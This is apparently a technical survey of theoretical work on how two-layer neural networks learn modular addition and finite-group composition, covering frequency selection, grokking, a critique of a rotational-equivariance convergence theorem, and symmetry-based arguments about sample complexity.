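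He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. They prove that if all frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates, with a probability that approaches 1 as the modulus grows. They also prove that the waves align and that a neuron starting with one frequency keeps it. These results require squaring neurons, the full table and weights small enough that the network's scores hardly affect the loss. One frequency therefore has to outgrow the others before the network begins to fit the table, and smaller starting weights leave more time for this. For fully random starting weights, where heights and shifts both vary, the evidence comes only from simulations.

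The result proved for ReLU neurons is weaker and covers a single gradient step. For a neuron with frequency k, the gradient also has components at some multiples of k, and their size falls as the inverse square of the multiple. The component at 3k, for example, is roughly a ninth the size of the one at k.

Squaring neurons are easier to analyse, but He and colleagues report that training with them is often unstable, because the few neurons that start with the best alignment grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. The growth formula above also explains this, because it magnifies small differences between neurons as well as between frequencies.

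### How single-frequency neurons add up to an answer

A single neuron of this kind is a poor calculator. Its scores contain the right wave, in x + y − n, along with other waves that depend on its particular shift. He and colleagues found that the shifts of neurons with the same frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle, and that the neurons had similar heights. Under these conditions, most of the other waves cancel. With perfect balance and equally many neurons at every frequency, the score of the answer n is proportional to

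$$-1+\frac d2\,[n=x+y]+\frac d4\,\big([n=2x]+[n=2y]\big),$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo d and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer, 1, gets 1.5. The answers 4 and 3, which are the doubles of 2 and 4, get 0.25 each, and the remaining two get −1.

The two false peaks arise because both inputs share one list of weights. Three neurons with shifts 120 degrees apart are enough for the cancellation. They form the upper row of Tian's six-neuron block, and the missing lower row would remove the false peaks. That row needs b = −a, which is impossible if both inputs use the same list. The networks that He and colleagues analyse can therefore be right on every input without being exact solutions for the squared loss. Those networks use cross-entropy loss, which depends on how far the right answer's output exceeds the others and approaches zero as the weights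 grow.

He and colleagues also built networks of 128 neurons by hand to see how much the balance matters. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight, and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. When they used all the frequencies but restricted the shifts to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than with a single frequency and evenly spread shifts.

If the neurons choose their frequencies independently, a network needs more neurons than frequencies to cover them all. For d = 23 there are 11 frequencies. Suppose each neuron is equally likely to choose any of them. The first neuron always covers a new one. Once i frequencies are covered, the next neuron brings a new one with probability (11 − i)/11, so the average wait is 11/(11 − i) neurons. Adding up the waits gives

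$$11\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{11}\Big)\approx 33.$$

At that point there are only three neurons per frequency on average, too few for most of Tian's blocks, and their random shifts don't cancel exactly. With 512 neurons the average is above 46, and the chance that any frequency is missing is less than one in 10¹⁹. A wide enough network therefore gets every frequency and a good spread of shifts by chance, without any coordination between neurons.

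Neurons do coordinate later, in the third stage of Tian's theory. The error signal then contains only what the network still gets wrong. For squaring neurons, Tian proves that once the hidden layer has learned some of the frequencies, the energy has local maxima only at the missing ones. Tian also proves that neurons with similar activations push each other apart. These effects should reduce the number of neurons a network needs.

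The choice of optimizer can have a similar effect. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, strengthens the directions in which the weights would otherwise change little. Tian analyses a simplified version that trains the neurons one after another. In that model, the expected number of neurons needed falls from 33, the figure for independent neurons, towards 11, the number of features.

### Two accounts of grokking

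To study grokking, He and colleagues withheld a quarter of the modulus-23 table and used a weight decay of 2.0. They divided the run into three stages.

In the first, the network memorised the training pairs. Its accuracy on the withheld pairs also rose to around 70 per cent, but only because a network with a single input list gives the same answer to 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. It therefore gets a withheld pair right if the reversed pair is in the training data, which is true of roughly 72 per cent of them. It failed completely on pairs withheld in both orders. The network first learned the training pairs that appeared in both orders, while its accuracy on the other training pairs dropped to zero, and then learned the rest.

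By the end of this stage, after about 2,200 steps, one frequency stood out in each neuron, but noise remained at other frequencies. In the second stage, the dominant frequency continued to grow while weight decay shrank the others, and the loss on withheld pairs fell sharply. When the third stage began around step 10,000, the training loss was so small that weight decay was the main influence left. It slowly removed the remaining noise until accuracy on the withheld pairs approached 100 per cent.

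In Tian's account, the hidden weights are still close to random when the network has memorised the data, and the output layer does the fitting. He and colleagues describe hidden weights that already contain most of the eventual solution at that point, and the late improvement is largely a clean-up. Both descriptions may be right for their own experiments, which differ in more than one respect. Tian's network had more neurons than training pairs, and He and colleagues' network had 512 neurons for about 400 pairs and small starting weights throughout. Nobody has varied the conditions systematically enough to show where one kind of grokking turns into the other.

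He and colleagues infer their three stages from measurements of one set-up, because their theorems assume training on the full table, where grokking can't occur. Tian proves a theorem about incomplete tables, but it covers only the peaks of the energy, not the whole path of training.

### One frequency after another

With very small starting weights, the loss often falls in steps separated by long flat stretches. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) turned this pattern into a procedure that approximates gradient flow. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones. Each dormant neuron adjusts its direction to increase its utility, the correlation between its output and the current error. A neuron's size grows in proportion to its utility, and the first one to reach a set size becomes active. The active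 neurons then jointly minimise the loss, which changes the error and so the utility of every remaining dormant neuron. The procedure repeats until no further improvement is possible.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues use a more general representation than arbitrary symbols. Each number is a shifted copy of one fixed pattern, in which some frequencies can be stronger than others. They prove that a squaring neuron has the highest utility when all three of its weight lists are waves at the pattern's strongest frequency and their shifts line up. They also prove that six such neurons, the same number as in Tian's larger blocks, are enough to reduce the loss as far as that frequency allows. That frequency then disappears from the error, and the next strongest takes its place.

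In a test with modulus 20, the pattern contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 neurons learned them in that order, using six neurons for each. The drops in the loss are proportional to the squares of the strengths, so they should be in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. The waiting times depend even more strongly on strength, since halving a frequency's strength multiplies the theoretical minimum wait by eight if neurons start from the same size.

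The utility also has local maxima at weaker frequencies, contrary to one part of the theorem by Kunin and colleagues. Suppose a neuron contains only a weaker frequency and shifts a small amount ε to a stronger one. The loss in utility is proportional to ε² and the gain to ε³, so the loss is larger when ε is small, and the neuron is at a local maximum. Some neurons can therefore settle on weaker frequencies from the beginning. The predicted order can still hold, because these neurons have lower utility and grow more slowly.

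In the usual task, where each number is an arbitrary symbol, the pattern is a single 1 among zeros. This pattern contains all frequencies equally, so their strength no longer determines the order. The random starting weights must determine it instead, as in the lottery that He and colleagues describe.

Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure matches gradient flow as the starting weights approach zero, but only for diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by two weights in succession. For modular addition, they rely on numerical agreement between the procedure and gradient flow. Their analysis also uses the full addition table, lets a group of neurons become active at once, and treats alignment as instantaneous when estimating the waiting times.

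### A proof for every finite group

The strongest theorem about single neurons so far is in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026), from the team behind the lottery result. The paper extends the analysis to every finite group and divides training into two parts. In the first, each weight list keeps length 1 and only its direction changes, while a small fixed factor keeps the scores low. The second part freezes the directions and lets the factor grow. Keeping the lengths fixed also prevents a few squaring neurons from outgrowing the rest.

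The main theorem is that, from random starting weights, each neuron converges with probability 1 to a single irreducible representation and its conjugate. The proof uses an energy, similar to the neuron's contribution to the wanted potentials, that measures how well the neuron's three weight lists fit together. Training raises this energy until the neuron comes to rest. The proof classifies all resting points and shows that the unwanted ones are either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero. In larger representations, the neuron's matrix of coefficients ends up with rank one, so a single pair of vectors determines all its entries.

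For addition modulo an odd number, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that a neuron is equally likely to settle on any frequency, which justifies the assumption behind the figure of 33 neurons. It also proves that the shifts are uniformly distributed, so in the limit of infinite width the right answer has the highest score for every pair. In the second part of training, the common factor then grows at least logarithmically and the cross-entropy loss falls to zero.

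This nearly answers whether training as a whole can reach the rule, but for a modified form of training. The network sees the full table, all neurons share one scale factor, and the convergence theorem applies to an approximation of the loss that is valid for small scores. The approximation can be as accurate as one likes over any fixed period, but not over unlimited time. The endpoint also has the false peaks at 2x and 2y, because this part of the analysis again uses one input list. The network gets every sum right but doesn't reach the minimum that Wang and Wang describe.

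Which frequency a neuron settles on is also only partly known. The same work proves that it is the one with the greatest height if all are aligned from the start, whereas He et al. assume equal heights and different alignments. With fully random weights, the main theorem guarantees that the neuron settles on one frequency but doesn't identify which.

For groups in which the order of the inputs matters, perfect accuracy is an experimental finding. Neurons are also spread less evenly across representations in these groups. In experiments with S4, the group of shuffles of four objects, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* found that neurons settled on larger representations more often, although smaller ones can reach higher energy. The proposed reason is that larger representations start with a larger share of a neuron's squared weight. A representation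 of dimension m has m² coefficients, so in S4 each three-dimensional representation starts with 9/24 of the squared weight on average, compared with 1/24 for the sign representation.

A head start can't explain every case. In S5 it would favor the six-dimensional representation, but all 20 networks trained by Jeong and colleagues learned a four-dimensional one.

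## The theorem that rotational symmetry leads to exact solutions

The convergence proofs for single neurons establish little about the network's potentials once the scores are no longer small. Wang and Wang analyze the potentials directly. According to their Theorem 4.2, in an infinitely wide network with enough symmetry, each potential moves towards its best value throughout training, independently of the others. If the theorem applied to modular addition, it would nearly settle whether the full trajectory reaches an exact solution, but its assumptions contradict each other for any network whose weights move.

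### The statement and its proof

In the infinite-width limit, the network is a probability distribution over neurons, and each neuron is a list z of D coefficients. Under gradient flow, a neuron moves with velocity −v(z), where

$$v(z)=\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial\rho_j}\,\nabla r_j(z).$$

As before, L is the loss as a function of the potentials ρ_j, and r_j(z) is the product that the neuron contributes to potential j. Wang and Wang call v the velocity field and the motion of the whole distribution a Wasserstein gradient flow, meaning that the distribution always changes in the way that lowers the loss fastest for the distance its neurons travel.

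The theorem has three assumptions:

- Gaussian start: the initial coefficients are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
- Odd degree: every potential averages a product of an odd number of coefficients, at least three.
- Equivariance: at every moment, v(Rz) = R v(z) for every rotation or reflection R of the D-dimensional space of coefficients. Rotating a neuron's coefficients therefore rotates its velocity in the same way. Mathematicians call the group of all these operations O(D).

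The conclusion is that each potential obeys

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}=-C_i(t)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\rho_i},\qquad C_i(t)>0,$$

where C_i depends on no potential other than ρ_i.

To prove this, Wang and Wang need the coupling matrix G to stay diagonal throughout training. They use Hermite polynomials to show that G is diagonal at the start because the weights are Gaussian. In this family of polynomials, the product of any two different members averages to zero under a Gaussian distribution. A product of distinct coefficients belongs to the family, and so do the entries of its gradient.

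O(D) includes the map from z to −z, which reverses the sign of every coefficient and leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged. If v is equivariant, the neurons at z and −z move in opposite directions and remain mirror images, so the distribution stays symmetric.

Finally, the parity argument from the start of training also applies at every later moment. As long as the distribution stays symmetric, the off-diagonal entries of G stay at zero because their rate of change is zero, so only the diagonal terms C_i = G_ii remain.

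The proof uses only the sign reversal, so the appendix includes a version that requires v only to be odd, meaning v(−z) = −v(z). In this version, the potentials can be averages of general Hermite polynomials.

The parity argument also applies to the diagonal of G, although Wang and Wang don't mention this. Under their assumptions, C_i is constant, so for a product of three distinct coefficients it stays at its starting value of 3 throughout training. That is odd, because the diagonal entries depend on the sizes of the weights, which should change as the network learns.

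### From separate equations to exact solutions

For a wanted potential in modular addition, the theorem extends the equation for the start of training to the whole run: dρ/dt = C(t)(1 − ρ), with constants absorbed into C(t). Wang and Wang replace C(t) with a constant bound C and conclude from the solution 1 − e^(−Ct) that ρ converges exponentially to 1. They write that the same effect applies to the other potentials. Training would then solve the task as if it were assigning true/false values to a list of logical variables.

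If C could vary over time, being positive would not be enough to guarantee convergence. The exponent is the integral of C(t) over time. If C(t) were e^(−t), for example, that integral would never exceed 1, and the potential would stop at about 0.63. Convergence needs a positive lower bound on C, which the theorem doesn't state.

Wang and Wang describe their results as an idealized foundation, not a comprehensive model. They suggest choosing an architecture that enforces the equivariance, which ordinary networks lack. They call the restriction to real parameters a "tacit but critical assumption". Their framework covers only Abelian groups and a fixed dataset.

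Another gap is that the lemma connecting potentials to Hermite polynomials assumes that no coefficient repeats within a potential, as a does in a²c. For d = 5, 32 of the 80 single-input potentials contain a square. These squares make G non-diagonal even at the start, as they do in Tian's setting.

### A velocity field that has to be zero

The check that follows is not a published finding, but anyone can repeat it with the formula for v.

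Take a single potential, the average of z₁z₂z₃, with the loss ½(ρ − 1)². At the Gaussian start ρ is 0 and the slope of the loss is −1, so each neuron moves in the direction

$$\nabla(z_1z_2z_3)=(z_2z_3,\;z_1z_3,\;z_1z_2).$$

Neurons at (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3) both move in the direction (6, 3, 2), because the minus signs cancel in pairs. Equivariance would require the second neuron to move in the direction (−6, −3, −2).

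The same thing happens whenever the products have an odd number of factors. Each entry of a product's gradient then has an even number of factors, so reversing the sign of every factor leaves the gradient unchanged. The velocity field v is a weighted sum of such gradients, so v(−z) = v(z). Equivariance also gives v(−z) = −v(z), so v(z) = 0 for every z.

If the field is zero everywhere, the derivative of the loss with respect to every potential is also zero, because the gradients of different products are linearly independent. The equation in Theorem 4.2 then becomes 0 = 0. The theorem still holds, but it covers only networks that have nothing left to learn when training begins, or that are stuck.

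Modular addition is not such a case. At the infinite-width Gaussian start, all potentials are 0 and the loss has slope −2 in each wanted potential, up to a positive constant. The velocity field is therefore nonzero, and the equivariance fails as soon as training starts.

The network's output leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that the distribution did stay symmetric. Then every neuron with weights (a, b, c) would have a partner with weights (−a, −b, −c), and for any pair of inputs their contributions would be

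$$c\,(a+b)^2\quad\text{and}\quad -c\,(-a-b)^2=-c\,(a+b)^2.$$

These cancel, so the network would output zero for every sum. Each wanted potential would stay at 0 instead of reaching the required 1, and for d = 5 the loss would stay at 0.8. The potentials would not move because of the same symmetry that keeps them separated in the proof.

Complex coefficients don't remove the conflict, because multiplying a, b and c each by −1 changes the sign of abc whether they are real or complex. The weaker version in the appendix has the same problem, since it keeps the condition that causes the conflict.

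Potentials of even degree would be compatible with the sign reversal, but they would still conflict with the full group O(D), which includes reflections that reverse the sign of one coefficient and leave the others unchanged. Such a reflection negates z₁z₂z₃z₄, so the average of this product is also zero under any distribution with the full symmetry.

Full rotational symmetry can't produce the networks seen in experiments. The reflections that fix a neuron z must, by equivariance, also fix its velocity, so the velocity must lie along the line through z and the origin. Each neuron could then grow or shrink but never turn. A neuron that started with a mixture of frequencies would keep the same mixture, whereas neurons in experiments settle on a single frequency.

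### Could an architecture enforce the symmetry?

Wang and Wang point out that v is equivariant if the loss doesn't change under rotations and reflections. The loss for modular addition can change under them. For example, reversing the signs of all the weights in an exact solution also reverses the signs of all its scores, so the right answer goes from the highest score to the lowest. For d = 5, this raises the loss from 0 to 3.2.

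If the architecture or loss had the required symmetry, a set of potentials and its negative would have the same loss. A smooth loss would then have zero gradient where all potentials are zero, which is where Gaussian initialization puts them. Within this framework, enforcing the symmetry would therefore prevent the network from starting to learn.

Wang and Wang also write that their result underscores the value, "if not the necessity", of geometric constraints. Even a sound version of the theorem would show only that such constraints are sufficient. The experiments are evidence against necessity, since most blocks in Tian's ordinary two-layer networks matched the algebra without any rotational constraint.

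The conclusion also doesn't follow without equivariance, because coupling between potentials can then build up after the first moment, even at infinite width.

There seems to be no correction or published reply on this point. The proceedings page for *Why Neural Networks Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025) has the same abstract as the version discussed here and no correction notice. He et al. compared their results with the theorem in February 2026. They credit Wang and Wang with formalising Tian's heuristic argument and don't object to the assumptions, but they note that a full analysis of how individual neurons align and compete was still missing.

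### Entropy and the number of free directions

Wang and Wang also use two theorems to argue that training simplifies the distribution of neurons by removing degrees of freedom. This would help explain why trained networks end up with so few kinds of neurons.

Many distributions share the same values of the potentials. In Theorem 4.3, Wang and Wang look for those with the lowest differential entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For example, a uniform distribution on an interval of width w has entropy log w. They conclude that the lowest-entropy distributions form a family with at most m dimensions, where m is the number of potentials.

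Their proof sets the derivative of the entropy to zero, subject to the constraints on the potentials, and obtains densities of the form

$$u(z)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,r_i(z)\Big).$$

Statisticians call this an exponential family. A zero derivative can mark a maximum or a minimum. Because entropy is a concave function of the density, such a density, if it exists, has the highest entropy the constraints allow, not the lowest.

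There is no lowest entropy. Given any finite list of neurons with the required potentials, we can replace each neuron with a small cloud around it in which the coefficients vary independently. The potentials stay exactly the same if no coefficient repeats within a product. Once the clouds no longer overlap, halving their width in every direction lowers the entropy by D log 2, and we can repeat this forever.

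Even the maximum needs the extra condition that the coefficients are confined to a bounded region. For a single potential, the density would be proportional to exp(λz₁z₂z₃), which grows without limit in some directions, so without that condition its total probability couldn't be 1.

A version in an appendix remark optimises in the right direction, minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a distribution is from a chosen reference distribution. The divergence is convex, so a zero derivative does mark a minimum, and the minimisers do form an exponential family. A Gaussian reference still isn't enough if the coefficients are unbounded, because the cubic term in the exponent eventually outgrows the quadratic one.

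This family is also unlikely to describe trained networks. The density above is positive everywhere, so the network would contain neurons with every mixture of frequencies. A family of distributions can have few parameters even if the neurons in each distribution remain as varied as they were at the start. The theorem also doesn't show that training approaches the family. Wang and Wang acknowledge that the loss does not penalise entropy, and look for a mechanism in the curvature of the loss.

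### Eigenvalues that do not cross zero

Theorem 4.4 concerns the second variation, which measures the curvature of the loss under small changes to the distribution of neurons. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions.

The first part of the theorem is sound. The loss depends on the distribution only through m potentials, so it has zero curvature in any direction that changes none of them. Therefore, at most m eigenvalues can be nonzero.

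This limit is weak in practice. Modular addition with d = 97 has about 1.78 million potentials, while Tian's exact solution with 288 neurons has only 83,808 weights, so a limit of m dimensions doesn't restrict such a network.

The second part, about change over time, relies on the assumptions of Theorem 4.2 and on a condition that combines the slope of L with its third derivatives. Wang and Wang conclude that the eigenvalues never increase and that there are at most m times when one of them crosses zero. They interpret each crossing as the loss of a degree of freedom.

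Their formula for an eigenvalue λ is

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=s^{\top}\Big(\frac{d}{dt}\nabla^2L\Big)s,$$

where s is a vector that depends on the eigenfunction and ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the potentials. For modular addition, the loss is quadratic in the potentials, so its second derivatives are constant and its third derivatives are zero. The extra condition then holds trivially, but the formula gives dλ/dt = 0. No eigenvalue moves, so none crosses zero. The theorem puts an upper limit on the number of crossings, and here that number is zero.

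This matches the check on the velocity field, since nothing can change if the neurons don't move. But zero crossings would also be impossible in a network that does learn. The nonzero eigenvalues are those of AK, where A = ∇²L and K is the matrix whose entries are the averages of the products r_i r_j. A has no negative eigenvalues because the squared loss is convex in the potentials, and K has none because its entries are averaged products of this form. The product of two such matrices can't have a negative eigenvalue, however the weights change during training.

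In actual training, an eigenvalue can even rise. For the single potential z₁z₂z₃ with the loss ½(ρ − 1)², the only nonzero eigenvalue is the average of (z₁z₂z₃)². It starts at 1, and working out the Gaussian averages for the real gradient flow gives

$$\lambda\approx1+81\,t^2,\qquad \rho\approx3t.$$

When the potential is a tenth of the way to its target, the eigenvalue has risen by about 9 per cent. The curvature in this direction increases as the weights grow, whereas according to the theorem it should stay constant or fall.

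The proof also assumes that all nonzero eigenvalues are distinct. This assumption fails for modular addition at the Gaussian initialization, where all the potentials that depend on both inputs have the same curvature. For d = 5, at least 64 eigenvalues are equal.

The interpretation also has a problem. Wang and Wang borrow it from renormalization group theory, a method in physics for studying which features of a system matter in the long run. In that theory, negative eigenvalues of a flow near a resting point mark stable directions, along which the system returns to rest. But gradient descent moves against the slope of the loss, so it is stable in directions where the loss curves upwards, and a negative eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian marks an unstable direction.

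The confusion probably comes from an earlier draft, where Wang and Wang define the operator as minus the second variation, which fits their interpretation of negative eigenvalues. The later version drops the minus sign but keeps the interpretation. Restoring the sign would fix the direction but not produce any crossings, because all the eigenvalues would be zero or negative from the start.

The draft claims more than the later paper. According to its main theorem, the distribution collapses onto a lower-dimensional set of neurons at each of several critical times. To prove this, Wang and Wang assume that the loss is displacement-convex, meaning it never curves downwards as neurons move in straight lines. They warn that real networks may violate this assumption.

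Modular addition violates the convexity assumption. Suppose every neuron has the coefficients (s, s, s) at one frequency and zeros elsewhere. The wanted potential is s³, which contributes −2s³ to that frequency's part of the loss, and the other terms that change with s grow like s⁶. The loss therefore curves downwards as s increases, for small positive s. The later version drops this assumption and the claim about collapse, and relies on equivariance instead.

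### Symmetries that leave room for learning

Several results related to these theorems do not depend on the disputed assumptions. The rules for adding and multiplying distributions of neurons still hold because they describe the set of solutions rather than the path of training. For products of distinct real coefficients, the exact separation at the start of training also holds at infinite width.

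He et al. connect training with the yes/no conditions in another way, by translating their findings about neurons into statements about potentials. If each neuron contains only one frequency, every potential that mixes different frequencies is zero. If the waves in each neuron are aligned, its contribution to the wanted potential is a positive real number, so the contributions add up instead of cancelling. These two properties don't guarantee every condition, because unwanted potentials within a single frequency must still cancel between neurons.

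*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* derives both properties from random starting weights without assuming rotational equivariance. Its neurons avoid the unwanted resting points with probability 1, whereas under the assumptions of Theorem 4.2 the whole distribution starts at a resting point and stays there.

The idea that symmetry can remove couplings is also sound. *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* (Hajjar and Chizat, 2022) proves that gradient flow in infinitely wide ReLU networks preserves a general class of symmetries shared by the target function and the input distribution. Such a symmetry can also restrict what the network computes. For example, the paper shows that when the target function is odd, the network's output evolves like that of a linear model.

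A distribution can also keep a rotational symmetry while its neurons move. In *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023), the neurons lie on a sphere and their distribution stays symmetric under rotations around one fixed axis. Unlike full O(D) symmetry, this leaves an axis along which the neurons can move, so the distribution of their coordinate along that axis is enough to describe the whole flow.

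For modular addition, Wang and colleagues derive the approximate separation of frequencies inside each neuron from the shift symmetries of the addition table, which form a much smaller group than O(D). To separate the potentials without stopping training, a symmetry has to change the unwanted products and leave the wanted ones unchanged. Flipping the sign of every coefficient doesn't work because it flips the sign of every product of three coefficients, including the wanted ones.

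## Symmetries the task and the architecture can supply

The shift symmetry of modular addition meets this requirement. Adding s to one input and t to the other adds s + t to the answer, so relabelling the numbers this way leaves the table unchanged. In an infinitely wide network trained on the whole table, this symmetry is enough to keep the potentials separate throughout training and bring each one to its required value, without the full rotational symmetry that Wang and Wang assume.

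### A calculation with shifts

No published paper seems to contain the calculation that follows, but it takes only the loss formula and some algebra. Let ω again be the complex number of size 1 at an angle of 360/d degrees. Moving a neuron's three weight lists by s, t and s + t places multiplies its coefficients by phases:

$$a_k\to\omega^{ks}a_k,\qquad b_k\to\omega^{kt}b_k,\qquad c_k\to\omega^{-k(s+t)}c_k.$$

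Shifting every neuron like this gives a network that treats x and y as the old one treated x + s and y + t, and shifts its answer to match. Its loss over all d² pairs is unchanged, because the same cells appear in a different order.

If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, a neuron and its shifted copies are equally likely at first. Gradient flow moves the shifted copies in step with the original, so they stay equally likely. The starting weights should be bounded because neurons grow faster than exponentially. With Gaussian weights, some neurons would start so large that they would reach infinity almost at once. If each weight starts at one of finitely many values, such as 0.1 or −0.1, the flow exists for all time.

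A shift multiplies the product behind the potential r with frequencies k₁, k₂ and k by

$$\omega^{(k_1-k)s+(k_2-k)t}.$$

The potential can't change under these shifts, because the distribution of neurons doesn't. With d = 5 and frequencies 1, 2 and 1, for example, a shift of t = 1 would rotate the potential by 72 degrees, so the potential must be 0, the only number unchanged by that rotation. In general, averaging the factor over all s and t gives zero unless k₁ = k₂ = k. For potentials that take both input coefficients from a, the factor is ω to the power (k₁ + k₂ − k)s − kt, whose average over t is zero because k isn't zero. The same holds for potentials that take both from b. Every unwanted potential is therefore exactly 0 throughout training.

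Their squared terms in the loss then have zero slope, so only the wanted potentials move the neurons. With ρ_k for the wanted potential at frequency k, and constants absorbed into the unit of time,

$$\frac{da_k}{dt}=(1-\rho_k)\,\overline{b_kc_k},$$

and likewise for b_k and c_k. Applying the product rule to a_k b_k c_k and averaging over the neurons gives

$$\frac{d\rho_k}{dt}=C_k\,(1-\rho_k),\qquad C_k=\mathbb E\big[|b_kc_k|^2+|a_kc_k|^2+|a_kb_k|^2\big].$$

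C_k is positive, but as with Theorem 4.2, that alone doesn't guarantee that ρ_k converges to 1. Here, the average of three positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, which leads to the lower bound C_k ≥ 3|ρ_k|^(4/3). Each ρ_k starts at 0, begins to rise because C_k is positive, and never falls. After any short initial period, C_k therefore stays above a fixed positive number, and ρ_k converges exponentially to 1.

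So in this idealised case the full trajectory reaches the minimum that Wang and Wang describe. The symmetry comes from the task and does not have to be built into the network.

The argument relies on a general result that Maass Martínez and Fontbona (2024) prove in *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. If the loss and the initial distribution of neurons share a symmetry, the distribution keeps it under gradient flow, provided the flow exists and is unique. To apply this result to trained networks, they assume a bounded activation function, which they call very restrictive and which rules out squaring. This problem does not arise if the starting weights take only finitely many values.

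The architecture still determines how much of the task's symmetry the network can use. In the networks of He and colleagues, both inputs share one weight list, so they can shift only by the same amount, s. The factor for a product of two input coefficients and c_k is then ω to the power (k₁ + k₂ − 2k)s, which is 1 whenever k₁ + k₂ = 2k. Symmetry therefore no longer removes the single-input potential with frequencies k, k and k, which produces the networks' false peaks at 2x and 2y.

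### Why this does not rule out a lookup table

These equations don't make a neuron keep only one frequency. The frequencies inside a neuron don't interact, and each contributes to its own potential. If one comes to dominate, the cause is small starting weights and the head start that He and colleagues describe, not the shift symmetry.

The lookup table has the same symmetry. Shifting the neuron that stores 1 + 2 = 3 by s = 1 and t = 2 gives the neuron that stores 2 + 4 = 1, and all d² shifts together give the whole table. Suppose training starts from a tiny version of the table, in which one neuron has the coefficient 0.1 at every frequency and the other d² − 1 neurons are its shifted copies. Every frequency then grows at the same rate, all the wanted potentials rise together from 0.001 to 1, and the unwanted ones stay at 0. Gradient flow arrives at an exact solution, the full-sized lookup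 table. Some other influence, such as weight decay, is needed to select between this solution and the single-frequency ones.

The calculation also requires the training data to include every cell of the table. If 2 + 4 is missing, a shift by s = 1 moves the blank to 3 + 4, which changes the training loss. Since shifts can move any cell to any other, a single blank breaks the symmetry, and the unwanted potentials can then move away from 0.

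Finite width breaks the symmetry too, unless the network contains all the shifted copies of each neuron, which takes at least 9,409 neurons for d = 97. Hajjar and Chizat likewise note that the symmetry in their theorem is only approximate with finitely many neurons. Maass Martínez and Fontbona measured the effect in a small experiment where each input was a pair of numbers, the symmetry swapped the two, and widths ranged from 5 to 5,000. When the target had the symmetry, the trained neurons came closer to a symmetric distribution as the width grew.

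They also distinguish a symmetric distribution from a stricter condition, in which the symmetry leaves each neuron unchanged. Designers often impose the stricter condition because it amounts to sharing weights. In modular addition, it would prevent the network from learning. A neuron unchanged by every shift has three constant weight lists, so it gives every answer the same score, and training could not change this because all the gradients would be zero. Maass Martínez and Fontbona prove with a different example that strictly symmetric neurons can miss the best solution even when the data have the symmetry.

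### Symmetry inside each neuron

A stronger kind of symmetry does force single frequencies. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, study networks whose output must stay the same when a group acts on the input. In the simplest case, the input is a list of d numbers, the group shifts the list around a circle, and one neuron with complex weights W computes

$$\Big|\sum_g W(g)\,x_g\Big|^2.$$

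If shifting a list never changes this output, then shifting W by one place can only multiply it by a phase. Since d shifts return W to its original form, the phase must be a multiple of 360/d degrees, and W is a wave of a single frequency.

Marchetti and colleagues prove this for every finite group, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies when the group is not commutative. If the weights are also orthogonal and suitably scaled, together they form the group's complete Fourier transform. The theorem applies when two sets of weights of the same size can compute the same function only if they differ by a phase, or by a unitary matrix in the general case. Several common types of neuron satisfy this condition if their weights are complex.

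This theorem doesn't cover the neurons in Tian's networks, which have real weights. A single neuron's contribution changes when the inputs and the answer shift together, and only a whole block has the symmetry. With real weights, even the simple neuron above fails, because a squared cosine response depends on the position of the input. Removing that dependence takes a cosine neuron and a sine neuron together. Marchetti and colleagues leave the real case open.

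Their theorem describes networks that are already invariant, so they ran experiments to test whether training produces such networks. They trained on pairs of signals, one of which was the other transformed by an unknown group element, with a loss that rewarded equal outputs for the two signals and orthogonal weights. To recover the group's multiplication table, they multiplied the weights for elements g and h, entry by entry or as matrices, and took the element whose weights were closest to the result as their product. This gave the correct table, up to a relabelling of the elements, for three groups with six or eight elements.

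This procedure turns approximate weights into an exact table, because small errors don't change which element is closest. When Marchetti and colleagues added random noise to the data, they still recovered the table in most of 20 runs until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.5, after which success fell sharply. But the architecture already contained information about the group, because the researchers set the sizes of the weight matrices to the dimensions of its irreducible representations. These dimensions are enough to distinguish the only two groups with six elements.

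### How much is left to learn

For modular addition, a designer who builds in the full shift symmetry has nearly written down the answer. Any function f with the symmetry satisfies

$$f(x,y)=f(0,0)+x+y,$$

so the only unknown is f(0, 0). A network with this property is right in every cell or wrong in every cell, and one training example decides which. Weaker symmetries leave more to learn. The table below gives the number of cells that someone would have to see, if well chosen, to know all the others.

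| Symmetry supplied | Cells needed, d = 5 | Cells needed, d = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 9,409 |
| Swapping the inputs keeps the answer | 15 | 4,753 |
| Adding s to one input and subtracting it from the other keeps the answer | 5 | 97 |
| Full shift symmetry | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the network is built so that its output depends only on the sum, but it must still learn which answer belongs to each sum. If the pairs are drawn at random, it takes about 500 draws on average to see each of the 97 sums at least once. This number grows like d log d, the same rate as in Tian's bound for ordinary networks, so building in this symmetry may save only a constant factor.

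Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, derive a saving of this kind for a method that fits smooth functions to noisy data. If the target is invariant under a finite group G, building in the invariance has the same effect as multiplying the number of samples by |G|, the number of elements in the group. They prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. For infinite groups the gain can be larger, because the symmetry reduces the number of dimensions in which the function varies.

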